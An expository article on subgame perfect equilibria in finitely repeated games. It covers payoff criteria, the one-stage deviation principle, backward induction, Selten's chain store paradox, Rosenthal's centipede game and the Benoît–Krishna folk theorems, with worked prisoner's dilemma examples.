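# Subgame perfect equilibria in long finite repeated games: how the payoff criterion decides which survive

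## Repeated games, subgames and ways to value a history

In a repeated game, the same players play a game several times, and each sees after every round what the others did. For example, two petrol stations at a crossroads set their prices every morning, and two countries that fish the same sea decide every season whether to keep to their quotas. If they met only once, each side would have a reason to take what it could get. Repetition also gives each side a reason to hold back, because the others can respond later to what it does now. Game theorists study which patterns of behaviour can last in such games when all the players pursue their own interests.

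The payoffs of a single round do not determine how a player ranks sequences of payoffs over many rounds. There are several reasonable rules for ranking these sequences, called payoff criteria, such as adding the payoffs up or giving early rounds more weight than late ones. A pattern of play may be an equilibrium under one criterion but not under another, even in games that end after a known number of rounds.

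### Stage games, histories and strategies

The game that the players repeat is the stage game, and each round is a stage. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Game A below is one version. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and player 1's payoff comes first. Osborne and Rubinstein's graduate textbook, *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), uses the same payoffs.

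| Game A | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player one unit more than cooperating whatever the other player does, with 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. The pair (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium of game A, meaning the only combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

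Game B adds a third action, E, to game A. If both players choose E, each gets 2.5. If only one does, both get 0. If neither does, the payoffs are the same as in game A.

In game B, (D, D) is still an equilibrium, and so is (E, E), because a player who leaves E while the other stays there drops from 2.5 to 0. A stage equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game played once. Game B has two stage equilibria in which the players do not randomise, and one of them is better for both players. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, is not an equilibrium of either game.

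Suppose the players play the stage game T times. A history is the record of all the actions they have taken so far. Game A has four possible histories after one stage, one for each cell of the table, and sixteen after two. A whole history covers all T stages and determines the sequence of stage payoffs that each player receives.

A strategy assigns an action to every history after which the player may have to move, including the empty history at the start. *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes by Slantchev (2004), gives the example of the grim trigger, under which a player cooperates at the first stage, continues to cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and otherwise defects forever. The number of strategies is large even in short games. With two stages of game A, a player chooses an action at five points, the start and the four histories of length one, which gives 2⁵ = 32 strategies.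 With three stages there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 points and more than two million strategies.

The stages that remain after a given history form a game of their own, called a subgame. The full game is the subgame after the empty history. The subgame after a history that covers every stage but the last is the stage game played once.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

The definition of Nash equilibrium carries over to repeated games, with strategies in place of actions. A profile (a list of strategies, one for each player) is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a better whole history by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. This condition is weak because it does not require that the others would want to respond to a departure as their strategies prescribe.

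In game A alone this makes little difference, because defecting is both the worst a player can do to the other and the action with the highest payoff in a single stage. Modica (2025), in *Notes for Repeated Games*, adds an action P (for punishment) that hurts both players. A player who plays C or D against P gets −1, and the one who chose P gets 0. If both choose P, each gets −2. Otherwise the payoffs are those of game A.

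The players meet twice and add up their payoffs. Each player cooperates at the first stage, then defects at the second if the other cooperated and chooses P if not. If both follow this strategy, each gets 3 and then 1, a total of 4. A player who defects at the first stage gets 4 but then faces P, against which the best available payoff is −1, so the total is 3. Defecting at the second stage brings no gain either, because both players already defect there. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium with cooperation at the first stage.

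Suppose that player 1 defects at the first stage. Player 2's strategy then prescribes P and player 1's prescribes D, so player 2 gets 0. Choosing D instead would give player 2 a payoff of 1. D gives player 2 a higher payoff than P against every action of player 1: 4 rather than 0, 1 rather than 0, and −1 rather than −2. Since no later stage follows, player 2 has no reason to carry out the threat. Player 1 can work this out and so need not fear it.

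Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. A strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, so that no player can gain by deviating after any history, including histories the profile never reaches. Modica's profile fails in the subgame that follows a first-stage defection. The requirement also explains why a strategy has to cover situations that the player's own plan rules out. Whether it is wise to defect today depends on what would happen after a defection, even if nobody ever defects. For this reason, Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual reading of a strategy as a mere plan of action is misleading. On the view he endorses, an equilibrium strategy describes the plan together with the considerations that make it optimal.

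### Ways to value a sequence of payoffs

Write x₁, x₂, …, x_T for the payoffs that a player receives at stages 1 to T. The simplest criterion is the sum:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T

The average is the same sum divided by the number of stages:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

For a fixed T, the sum and the average rank histories alike, because dividing every total by the same positive number cannot change their order. A profile is therefore subgame perfect under the sum exactly when it is subgame perfect under the average. But a gain is smaller under the average, where one extra unit at one stage of a thousand-stage game adds only 0.001. This matters when players ignore small gains, but it does not affect exact equilibria.

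The discounted sum gives less weight to later stages. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the value of the sequence is

x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + … + δ^(T−1)x_T

A low δ describes an impatient player, and economists also use δ for the chance that the game will continue for another stage. Many authors multiply the discounted sum by (1 − δ)/(1 − δ^T). Slantchev does this to put the result in the same units as a stage payoff, so a player who gets 2 at every stage has a discounted average of 2, however long the game lasts. For given δ and T the multiplier is a constant, so the discounted average ranks histories just as the discounted sum does.

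Discounting can rank histories differently from the simple sum, as three stages of game A show. A player who exploits a cooperator once and then faces mutual defection receives 4, 1, 1. A player who starts with mutual defection and then moves to mutual cooperation receives 1, 3, 3. A player who is exploited once and then exploits the other player twice receives 0, 4, 4.

| Criterion | 4, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 3 | 0, 4, 4 |
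|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Discounted sum, δ = 0.9 | 5.71 | 6.13 | 6.84 |
| Discounted sum, δ = 0.5 | 4.75 | 3.25 | 3 |

With δ = 0.9 the ranking is the same as under the simple sum. With δ = 0.5 it is completely reversed. The sequences 4, 1, 1 and 1, 3, 3 swap places when δ is about 0.82, so even a moderately impatient player can rank sequences differently from the simple sum.

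If the game never ends, the plain sum is of no use. Without discounting, as the economist Rasmusen notes, the sum of endlessly many payoffs is generally infinite, so the player needs something else to maximise. The discounted sum still works, since the weights shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Two other criteria treat all stages equally. Under the limit of means, a player values an endless sequence by its long-run average payoff. Such an average need not exist, because the running average may go up and down forever, and so Osborne and Rubinstein define the criterion by comparison. The sequence x is better than y if there is some ε > 0 such that

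[(x₁ − y₁) + … + (x_T − y_T)] / T > ε

for all T from some point on. The overtaking criterion has the same form without the division by T: x is better than y if, from some point on, the running total of x stays ahead of the running total of y by more than some fixed ε > 0.

Suppose that each of the three sequences in the table continues with a payoff of 1 at every later stage forever. Under the overtaking criterion, 0, 4, 4 is best and 4, 1, 1 is worst, because the running totals stay one unit apart from the third stage on. Under the limit of means, all three are equally good, since each has a long-run average of 1. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, works with overtaking because the limit of means ignores payoffs in any finite stretch of time. He also proves that no function assigning a number to each sequence can reproduce the overtaking ranking,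 so the criterion can rank one sequence above another without giving either a value.

The limit of means and discounting can also rank long waits differently. Suppose a player can have either a payoff of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or M zeros followed by 1 forever. Under the limit of means the player prefers to wait, however large M is. Under discounting with δ = 0.9, waiting is better only if M is at most 21. Osborne and Rubinstein admit that unlimited patience may look strange, but suggest nationalist struggles as a case in which people do put the long run first in this way.

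### Testing a profile one departure at a time

Showing directly that a profile is subgame perfect requires comparing each player's strategy with every other strategy in every subgame. In twenty stages of game A, a player has to act after about 366 billion histories, and so has two to that power strategies. The one-stage deviation principle makes the task manageable. In a finite game with an additive criterion (the simple sum, the average or the discounted sum), a profile is subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, after any history, by changing their action at that one point and then returning to their strategy.

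One direction is trivial, since a single departure is a kind of deviation. For the other, suppose that some more complicated deviation is profitable, and take one that changes the player's action at the fewest histories. The player changes nothing after the longest of these histories. If the change there brought no gain in the subgame that starts at that history, undoing it would leave a profitable deviation with fewer changes, which is a contradiction. So that change is by itself a profitable single departure.

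In three stages of game A with the simple sum, let both players follow the grim trigger. A player who defects at the first stage gets 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 instead of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. After cooperation at the first stage, a player who defects at the second gets 4 + 1 = 5 from the remaining stages instead of 3 + 3 = 6. After cooperation at the first two stages, a player who defects at the third gets 4 instead of 3, so the profile is not subgame perfect. Permanent defection by both players is subgame perfect under all three additive criteria and for any number of stages. After any history, a player who cooperates once gets 0 instead of 1 at that stage, and the other player's later behaviour stays the same. This calculation does not depend on the history or on δ.

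A small change in the wording of a strategy can determine whether it is subgame perfect. Slantchev describes a "naïve" grim trigger, under which a player defects forever if the *other* player has defected but ignores their own defections. Suppose both players use it and player 2 alone defects at the first stage. Player 1 now defects. Player 2, who has only seen player 1 cooperate, is supposed to cooperate again, which gives 0 at the next stage and 1 at each stage afterwards. Player 2 does better by departing from the strategy once and defecting immediately, which gives 1 at every stage, so the naïve version is not subgame perfect. The ordinary grim trigger is subgame perfect in the infinitely repeated game when δ is high enough.

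The principle also holds for endless games with discounting, but it can fail under other criteria, such as the limit of means. Suppose both players in endless game A always cooperate, whatever has happened. Neither can gain by defecting at a single stage, because one extra unit does not change a long-run average. But a player who defected at every stage would raise that average from 3 to 4, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

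### A known end or none

Under the simple sum, game A has only one subgame perfect equilibrium whether it is repeated twenty times or a million, and in it both players defect after every history. The endless version has a great many, including some with permanent cooperation. Theorists call this gap the "finite horizon paradox", and it troubles them because a million rounds would seem practically the same as endless repetition. The gap also makes the choice between a finite and an endless model very important, and theorists disagree about which suits a long relationship.

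In the 1979 paper, Rubinstein called a finite sequence of identical games an inadequate model of repetition, since players who know the number of rounds will treat the last as a single game, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. He granted that an infinite planning horizon was unrealistic, but considered it an approximation to the situation he wanted to describe. In the 1991 paper he argued more generally that a good model should contain the factors that the decision makers themselves perceive as relevant, which need not coincide with the physical rules of the world. People die and contracts run out, but if the players don't take the last round into account, a model without one describes their situation better.

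In their textbook, Osborne and Rubinstein accept this as a starting point, then disagree in separately initialled remarks. Rubinstein considers laboratory subjects who play the prisoner's dilemma twenty times for dollars. He believes their reasoning is closer to that of an endless game than a twenty-round one, because they are likely to ignore the end until they are very close to it. Osborne agrees that such subjects do not behave as the unique subgame perfect equilibrium requires. But he finds it uninteresting that their behaviour matches some equilibrium of the endless game, because that game has so many equilibria that almost any behaviour would match one. He attributes the finite game's failure to predict their behaviour more to backward induction than to the finite horizon, and expects a better explanation to come from some variant of the finite game.

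Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, are blunter, finding Rubinstein's reasons "difficult to fathom" and the idea that otherwise rational players see twenty rounds as infinitely many "rather curious". Their more substantial objection is that people in experiments typically change their behaviour as the end approaches, which little in a model without an end would suggest. They write that some finite models do better, including those in which players are unsure about each other or are content with a good enough result. This is a fair objection to modelling the whole of a short experiment as an endless game, and Rubinstein partly concedes it by making an exception for the rounds close to the end. The objection is weaker against the claim that players may disregard the end while it is still distant.

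Benoît and Krishna doubt that the argument can be won, and the revised version of their paper, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1999), calls the attempt to settle it misleading as well as unnecessary. Repetition can create new equilibria even when the horizon is finite, since a stage game with several equilibrium payoffs, such as game B, can have many equilibria when it is repeated for enough rounds. An endless horizon does not guarantee new equilibria either. Benoît and Krishna construct an endless prisoner's dilemma, with discount factors that fall from stage to stage, in which the players can get nothing better than the payoff of mutual defection. They propose to treat every repeated game, finite or endless, as a finite stretch of play followed by an "end-game", and to ask whether that end-game has enough different equilibria to make a threat effective.

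## Why play reduces to the stage equilibrium when there is only one

If a stage game has exactly one Nash equilibrium and the players repeat it a known number of times, the repeated game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players choose the stage equilibrium at every stage, whatever has happened before. Under the additive criteria, this holds for any number of stages T and any discount factor δ up to and including 1, where δ = 1 gives the simple sum. The players must choose the stage equilibrium in the last stage, so they cannot use that stage to reward or punish earlier choices. They therefore also choose the stage equilibrium in the second-to-last stage, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage.

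### The proof

Let a* be the only equilibrium of the stage game, and let gᵢ(a) be player i's stage payoff when the players choose a. If a* involves randomising, the payoffs are expected values. The proof is by induction on the number of stages left.

Suppose one stage is left. Player i has already collected some amount K, and the last stage adds δ^(T−1)gᵢ(a). The players cannot change K, and δ^(T−1) is positive, so neither affects which action is best against the others' choices. The players therefore face the stage game itself, and their strategies must prescribe its only equilibrium, a*, after every history.

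Now suppose that the players choose a* in all remaining stages whenever k stages are left, and consider a history with k + 1 stages left. Whatever they do now, they will play a* in the k stages that follow. Measured from the current stage, player i therefore gets

gᵢ(a) + (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) gᵢ(a*)

The current choice a appears only in the first term, so the other terms add the same constant to all of a player's current payoffs. This doesn't change the player's best replies, so a must again be an equilibrium of the stage game, and a* is the only one. The argument extends the result from k remaining stages to k + 1, and so back to the first stage.

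Repeating a* is indeed an equilibrium. A player who deviates once gains nothing at that stage, because a* is a stage equilibrium, and does not affect later play. By the one-stage deviation principle, longer deviations do not bring a gain either.

For example, when game A is played for three stages under the simple sum, there are sixteen possible histories before the last stage. If both players have cooperated twice, each has 6, and in the last stage a player chooses between totals of 9 and 10 if the other cooperates, and between 6 and 7 if the other defects. If player 1 has cooperated twice while player 2 defected, player 1 has 0 and chooses between 3 and 4, or between 0 and 1. After each of the sixteen histories, defecting gives a player one more unit than cooperating, so both defect and each gets 1 from the last stage.

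At the second stage, each player can therefore add 1 to every payoff in the table of game A. Mutual cooperation is now worth 4, exploiting the other player 5, being exploited 1 and mutual defection 2. Defecting is still better by one unit, so both defect. At the first stage, the two later stages are worth 2 to each player without discounting, and 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 with δ = 0.9. The next table gives player 1's payoff from the whole game for each choice at the first stage.

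| First-stage choices (player 1, player 2) | Game A once | Three stages, simple sum | Three stages, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 5 | 4.71 |
| C, D | 0 | 2 | 1.71 |
| D, C | 4 | 6 | 5.71 |
| D, D | 1 | 3 | 2.71 |

Each column is the first column plus a constant. Lengthening the game changes only the constant, which for a million stages is 999,999 under the simple sum and just under 9 with δ = 0.9. Discounting makes a late defection less tempting when viewed from the start, where one extra unit at the third stage is worth 0.81. But the gain never falls to zero, and the player deciding at the third stage compares payoffs within that stage anyway. The argument does not apply to the infinitely repeated game because there is no last stage from which to begin.

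Smith (1995) shows in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* that the same induction also covers some stage games with more than one equilibrium. If each player gets the same payoff in every stage equilibrium, the players may switch between equilibria, but the future is worth the same after every history. Each player therefore gets the stage equilibrium payoff in every subgame perfect equilibrium. If the payoffs differ, as in game B, the last stages can be worth more or less to a player, and Benoît and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that under weak conditions a very different result holds for long games.

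### What the proof needs from the payoff criterion

The proof depends on some properties of how players rank whole histories, not on the exact weights of the discounted sum. The additive criteria have all of these properties.

Strict separability means that improving one stage and leaving the others unchanged always makes the whole history strictly better. The proof uses this property at every stage to rule out any play other than a*. The property fails under the limit of means and when players ignore small gains. Cooperating at the last stage may then be no worse than defecting by a player's payoff criterion, so the induction cannot start.

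The ranking must also be transitive along the whole chain of stages. One can compare a plan that departs from a* many times with a* at every stage by undoing the departures one by one. If no step makes the history worse, transitivity implies that a* at every stage is at least as good as the original plan. Without transitivity, a plan that departs from a profile at many stages may be better than the profile even if no single departure is. This happens to permanent cooperation in endless game A under the limit of means, and in a thousand stages of game A if the players cannot notice a difference of 0.001 in the average payoff. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, call the property "huge transitivity" when the chain is too long to count, and note that backward induction is not reliable without it.

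Finally, past payoffs must not affect how players rank what remains. In the proof, the amount K dropped out because it was the same whatever the player did next. If players take more risks when they are ahead, K no longer drops out, and a stage equilibrium in which players randomise can change with the history. This problem does not arise in Game A, where defecting is better and players do not randomise.

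### Twenty towns and one chain store

The economist Reinhard Selten doubted that people would follow the induction argument even if they understood it. His example, in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), is a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one local competitor, who may open a rival shop. The competitors decide in order, from town 1 to town 20, and everyone learns each decision immediately. If a competitor enters, the store responds either cooperatively, by sharing the market, or aggressively, with a price war.

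| What happens in a town | Competitor's payoff | Chain store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, store cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store is aggressive | 0 | 0 |

Each competitor plays only once, while the store adds up its payoffs from all 20 towns. The game in a single town has two Nash equilibria. In one, the competitor enters and the store cooperates. In the other, the competitor stays out because the store would fight. The second is not subgame perfect, because once a competitor enters, the store gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by fighting. Since the moves within a town are sequential, the induction requires the stage game to have only one *subgame perfect* equilibrium, which it does.

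In town 20 the store has no later competitor to deter, so it cooperates, and the competitor expects this and enters. In town 19 the store knows that the last competitor will enter whatever it does now. Fighting would give it 0 now and 2 in town 20, while cooperating gives it 2 in both towns, so it cooperates again and competitor 19 enters as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the store ends up with 40.

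According to the deterrence argument, the store can do much better by planning to fight every entrant in the first 17 towns and cooperate in the last three. If the first 17 competitors believe this and stay out, the store earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of the 17 enter and the store fights all of them, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, one unit more than under induction.

The deterrence plan has the store fight entry up to town 17 and accept it in towns 18 to 20. A price war in town 17 could only be profitable if it kept out later competitors, but the store plans to accept them anyway. It therefore has no reason to fight in town 17, and competitor 17 has no reason to stay out. The same simple argument then applies to town 16 and to each earlier town. Selten found the disagreement between this reasoning and plausible behaviour "disturbing", and concluded that even well-informed players would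 disobey the theory. He explained this by limited rationality. People can decide by routine, by imagining how events might unfold or by formal reasoning, and someone who understands the rational solution need not act on it.

Another criticism concerns what the competitors believe after a surprise. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagines a competitor in town 8 who has watched the store fight seven entrants in a row. By the induction argument, this competitor should still expect cooperation. But if competitors 8 to 16 stay out, the store earns 9 × 5 = 45 from those towns, more than the 40 it would get from cooperating everywhere, so its aggression may have been sensible after all. Subgame perfection rules out this reasoning because it requires everyone to expect equilibrium play in the remaining towns, no matter how often the store has departed from it.

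The best-known answers to the paradox change what the players know. Trockel summarises two such models from 1982, one by Kreps and Wilson and the other by Milgrom and Roberts, in which the competitors think there is a small chance that the store profits from price wars or can only fight. An ordinary store then gains by fighting early entrants, because each price war makes the competitors more likely to think it is aggressive. Most of them stay out until the last few towns. The induction no longer applies, because past behaviour now carries information about future behaviour.

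Trockel keeps the payoffs fully known but has the store choose its response in each town without knowing whether the competitor has entered. Staying out and responding aggressively then form a second acceptable equilibrium in a single town, and the store can use it to build a reputation. Trockel considers the change of order harmless, because the store's choice takes effect only if the competitor enters. This is hard to accept, because in Selten's version the store gives in when it sees a rival's shop open, and in Trockel's version it cannot see this before choosing.

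### A game that either player can end

*Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) describes a game closely related to the chain store problem, which later became known as the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each can either stop the game or pass the move to the other. The version below has only four moves but ends with the same payoffs as Rosenthal's example.

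| Move | Who decides | Payoffs if this player stops (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 6, 6 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 5, 9 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 8, 8 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 7, 11 |
| Nobody stops | – | 10, 10 |

At move 4, player 2 stops to get 11 rather than 10. Player 1 expects this and stops at move 3 to get 8 rather than 7. By the same reasoning, player 2 stops at move 2 to get 9 rather than 8, and player 1 stops at move 1 to get 6 rather than 5. The game ends with 6 each, although both players would get 10 if they always passed.

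In the chain store game, a threat can deter entry in a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect. In the centipede game, no threat can support a different outcome, because player 1 stops at the first move in every Nash equilibrium. If play ended at a later move, the player who moved just before could gain one unit by stopping first. If nobody stopped, player 2 could gain one unit by stopping at the last move.

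The centipede game is not a repeated game in the usual sense, because the players receive a single payoff at the end rather than a sum of stage payoffs. Sakahara and Sato nevertheless build it from repeated stages. Each stage consists of a move by each player, and the next begins only if both pass. The induction then requires more than a unique stage equilibrium. The players must also rank histories of different lengths, and they must be indifferent between the game ending after both have passed and continuing to a stage in which player 1 stops at once.

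The four-move game can show what happens otherwise. Moves 1 and 2 form the first stage, and if the game ended after two passes, each player would get 8. If every outcome from move 3 onwards gives both players 2 more, player 1 still stops at move 3, but each player now gets 10. Player 2 therefore passes at move 2, where stopping would give them 9, and player 1 passes at move 1, where stopping would give them 6. Yet in each stage taken alone, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is still for player 1 to stop at once.

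Rosenthal did not think that sensible people would always stop at the first move. He asked people to imagine that they could either take x dollars or let an anonymous, very sensible stranger decide. The stranger could leave both of them with nothing, or give them a million dollars and get one dollar. Most were willing to take some x below a million, so they did not treat the stranger's self-interest as completely certain. Rosenthal proposed that players assign probabilities to each other's moves, as they would for a chance event, and then work backwards with those probabilities.

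In Rosenthal's illustration, a player makes the better of two choices with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, where D is the difference in their expected payoffs, or with certainty if this exceeds 1. At move 4, D is 1, so player 2 stops with probability 0.9. Passing at move 3 is then worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 to player 1, compared with 8 for stopping, so player 1 stops with probability 0.78. At move 2, player 2 gets 9 by stopping and expects about 8.7 from passing, so the probability of stopping falls to about 0.64. At move 1 of the four-move version, player 1 expects slightly more than 6 from passing, which is better than stopping. In Rosenthal's longer example, the probability of passing reaches 1 before the backward calculation gets to the first move.

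A small doubt about the last move grows as one reasons backward. Rosenthal argued that the same could happen in the chain store game. If competitor 20 is not quite sure of a peaceful response, entering is less attractive, so the store loses less by fighting competitor 19, who then has more reason to worry than competitor 20 had. Most competitors therefore stay out. Rosenthal gave no general rule for finding the probabilities and called this a major gap in the method. His approach keeps backward induction and the payoffs but drops the assumption that every player is certain the others will choose their best action.

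### What Nash equilibrium still allows

The uniqueness result applies to subgame perfect equilibria. There can be more Nash equilibria, because they may include threats that nobody would want to carry out. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the example of a chain store that would fight any competitor that entered. A competitor would get 0 by entering instead of 1 by staying out, so none enters, and the store earns 5 in each of 20 towns without a price war.

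In a stage game with simultaneous moves and one equilibrium, the possibilities for repeated play depend on the minmax payoff, the lowest stage payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In game A the minmax payoff is 1, the same as the stage equilibrium payoff, so the players cannot punish each other more severely than by playing the equilibrium.

Game A has only one Nash equilibrium *outcome*, however often the players repeat it. On any path of play that includes cooperation, a player who cooperates at the last stage where anyone does can gain one unit immediately by defecting instead. After that stage the player would get only 1 per stage on the original path, and can secure that much by defecting until the end. So no Nash equilibrium path contains any cooperation. But the equilibrium strategies are not unique. Rasmusen mentions a player who defects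 until the other has cooperated ten times, and then cooperates forever. Against an opponent who always defects, this strategy is as good as any other, because the opponent never cooperates.

A more severe punishment changes the result. Modica's game, which adds the action P to game A, still has (D, D) as its only stage equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each. But a player who faces P can get at most −1, so the minmax payoff is −1. The threat of P, which sustained cooperation in the two-stage version, works with any number of stages T under the simple sum. Suppose both players cooperate through stage T − 1 and defect at stage T, and each responds to any departure by the other with P until the end. A player who defects at stage T − 1 gains 1 but then loses at least 2 by getting at most −1 instead of 1. Departing earlier loses more, and at the last stage both players already choose their best action.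 In a thousand stages each player earns 999 × 3 + 1 = 2,998, while the only subgame perfect equilibrium pays 1,000.

Benoît and Krishna (1987), in *Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games*, showed in general that if the only stage equilibrium gives every player more than the minmax payoff, Nash equilibria of long repeated games can come close to any feasible average payoffs above the minmax levels. The construction is similar to the one in Modica's game. The players follow the desired path and finish with S rounds of the stage equilibrium. If one player departs from the path, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff until the end. Since the stage equilibrium gives each player more than this, the loss from missing S rounds of it outweighs any gain from departing if S is large enough. S does not have to grow with T, so in a long game the last S rounds hardly affect the average.

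The discount factor δ matters here, unlike in the proof for subgame perfect equilibria. In Modica's game the threatened loss of 2 comes one stage after the gain of 1, so one final round of mutual defection is enough only if δ is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.4 the players need two such rounds, which make the discounted loss 2 × (0.4 + 0.16) = 1.12. If δ is below one third, no number of final rounds is enough, because the discounted losses never add up to 1.

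The general result covers stage games in which the equilibrium gives every player more than their minmax payoff. In game A, it gives no player more. In other games, it gives only some players more, so only they have something to lose in the last stages. *Finitely repeated games* (González-Díaz, 2006) also covers these games, and characterises exactly which payoffs Nash equilibria can approximate when players repeat a given stage game finitely many times.

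## How several stage equilibria let the last stages reward earlier play

In the last stage of game A, each player gets 1 whatever has happened before, so the players cannot use that stage to reward cooperation. In the last stage of game B, they can play either of two stage equilibria, (E, E) for 2.5 each or (D, D) for 1 each. They can therefore make this choice depend on earlier play, and a player who defects early can lose 1.5 at the end.

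### Cooperation in game B

Suppose the players play game B twice and add up their payoffs. Both cooperate at the first stage, then choose E at the second stage if both cooperated and defect otherwise. The table shows player 1's payoff for the first-stage choices that game B shares with game A.

| First-stage choices (player 1, player 2) | Game B once | Two stages, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 5.5 |
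| C, D | 0 | 1 |
| D, C | 4 | 5 |
| D, D | 1 | 2 |

In game A, the later stages added the same amount to every row. Here the second stage adds 2.5 after mutual cooperation and 1 after anything else. Against a cooperator, a player who defects at the first stage gets 5 instead of the 5.5 from cooperating, and one who chooses E gets only 1. Neither deviation is profitable, and the players choose a stage equilibrium after every possible first-stage outcome, so the profile is subgame perfect.

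In a game of T stages, let both players cooperate until the last m stages and then choose E. If anyone departs from this, both defect until the end. The closing stages and the punishment consist of stage equilibria, so only a departure from mutual cooperation could bring a gain. A player who defects at the last cooperative stage gains 1 and then gets 1 instead of 2.5 at each of the m closing stages. Cooperation therefore holds if

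1.5(δ + δ² + … + δᵐ) ≥ 1

Defecting earlier is less attractive. It brings the same gain, but it also costs the player 2 at every cooperative stage that remains.

| Closing stages m | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 0.418 |
| 5 | 0.403 |

Under the simple sum (δ = 1), one closing stage is enough, since a defector gains 1 but then loses 1.5. With δ = 0.5, the defector loses only 0.75 over one closing stage but 1.125 over two, so two are enough. With δ = 0.4, the total discounted loss approaches 1 as the number of closing stages m grows but never reaches it, so at δ = 0.4 or below this punishment can't deter defection, however many closing stages there are.

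A harsher punishment lowers the thresholds for δ a little. Game B has a third stage equilibrium, in which each player chooses D with probability 5/7 and E with probability 2/7. Each player's expected payoff is then 5/7, the minmax payoff, so no punishment can be harsher. If the players respond to a defection by playing this equilibrium, one closing stage is enough for any δ of at least 0.56, and as the closing phase gets longer, the threshold approaches about 0.36 instead of 0.4.

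In the endless version of game B, the threat of permanent mutual defection sustains cooperation when δ is at least 1/3, because a defector loses 2 at every later stage. With δ = 0.35, this threat works in the endless game but not in a game of a million stages, because after the last cooperative stage of the finite game a player can expect only 2.5 per stage, not 3. Benoît and Krishna point out that, for a fixed discount factor, very long finite games and endless games do not in general have the same equilibrium payoffs, even when each player has several stage equilibrium payoffs.

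With the simple sum and one closing stage, each player gets 3(T − 1) + 2.5 over T stages, an average of 3 − 0.5/T. That average is 2.75 for two stages, 2.95 for ten and 2.9995 for a thousand. The players can never cooperate at the last stage, but that stage affects the average less as T grows. If they played only stage equilibria, neither could average more than 2.5.

The players can also reach unequal payoffs. Suppose they repeat a cycle of (C, C), (C, C) and (C, D), then finish with two stages of (E, E). Player 1 gets 3, 3 and 0 in each cycle and player 2 gets 3, 3 and 4, so their averages approach 2 and 3.33 as the number of cycles grows. Player 1 is most tempted to defect at the second stage of the last cycle. Defecting there gains 1 but lowers player 1's total over the remaining three stages from 0 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 to 3. With only one closing stage, the later total would fall only from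 2.5 to 2, so player 1 would defect.

The punishment in game B hurts both players equally. After a defection, each would get 1.5 more at every closing stage if they forgave it and both chose E anyway. If they expected to forgive, the threat would not deter defection. The fact that both would gain by forgiving does not rule out the threat under subgame perfection, which only requires that neither player can gain by deviating alone in any subgame.

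### The theorem of 1985

Benoît and Krishna proved in 1985 that repetition has the same effect in a large class of stage games. Their theorem requires every player to have at least two different payoffs among the stage equilibria, as in game B. It also requires the feasible payoffs to vary in as many independent directions as there are players, so that one player's payoff can fall without another's falling too. If both conditions hold, then for any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the minmax payoff, every sufficiently long game has a subgame perfect equilibrium whose average payoffs come as close to that combination as one likes. The original theorem used the average without discounting. With two players, the second condition is unnecessary.

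The threat of a stage equilibrium was enough to support the examples in game B, but in other games the players may need a harsher threat. Suppose game B also contained Modica's action P, so that a player who chooses C, D or E against P gets −1. The stage equilibria stay the same, but the minmax payoff falls to −1. Now take a path on which player 1's payoff alternates between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. The threat of a stage equilibrium cannot support this path in a long game, because even the worst stage equilibrium gives player 1 about 0.71 per stage. To keep player 1 on the path, player 2 has to threaten to use P.

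Player 2 needs a reason to carry out this threat, since playing D against D gives a higher payoff than playing P. Benoît and Krishna's construction gives the players such a reason in two ways, depending on how many stages are left.

Well before the end, the players respond to a departure as they would in an endless game, by holding the player who departed to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of stages. If someone refuses to help, the others punish that player instead. After the punishment, the players move to a path chosen so that each player gets more after punishing than after departing. This is why the theorem requires that payoffs can vary independently.

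Near the end, there is no longer enough time for this, so the players reserve the last S stages for stage equilibria. If nobody has departed late in the game, they play each player's best stage equilibrium in turn. If player i has departed late, they repeat player i's worst stage equilibrium until the end. No one wants to depart from either sequence, and if S is large enough, player i loses more than the late departure could have gained. As in Benoît and Krishna's construction for Nash equilibria, S does not have to grow with T.

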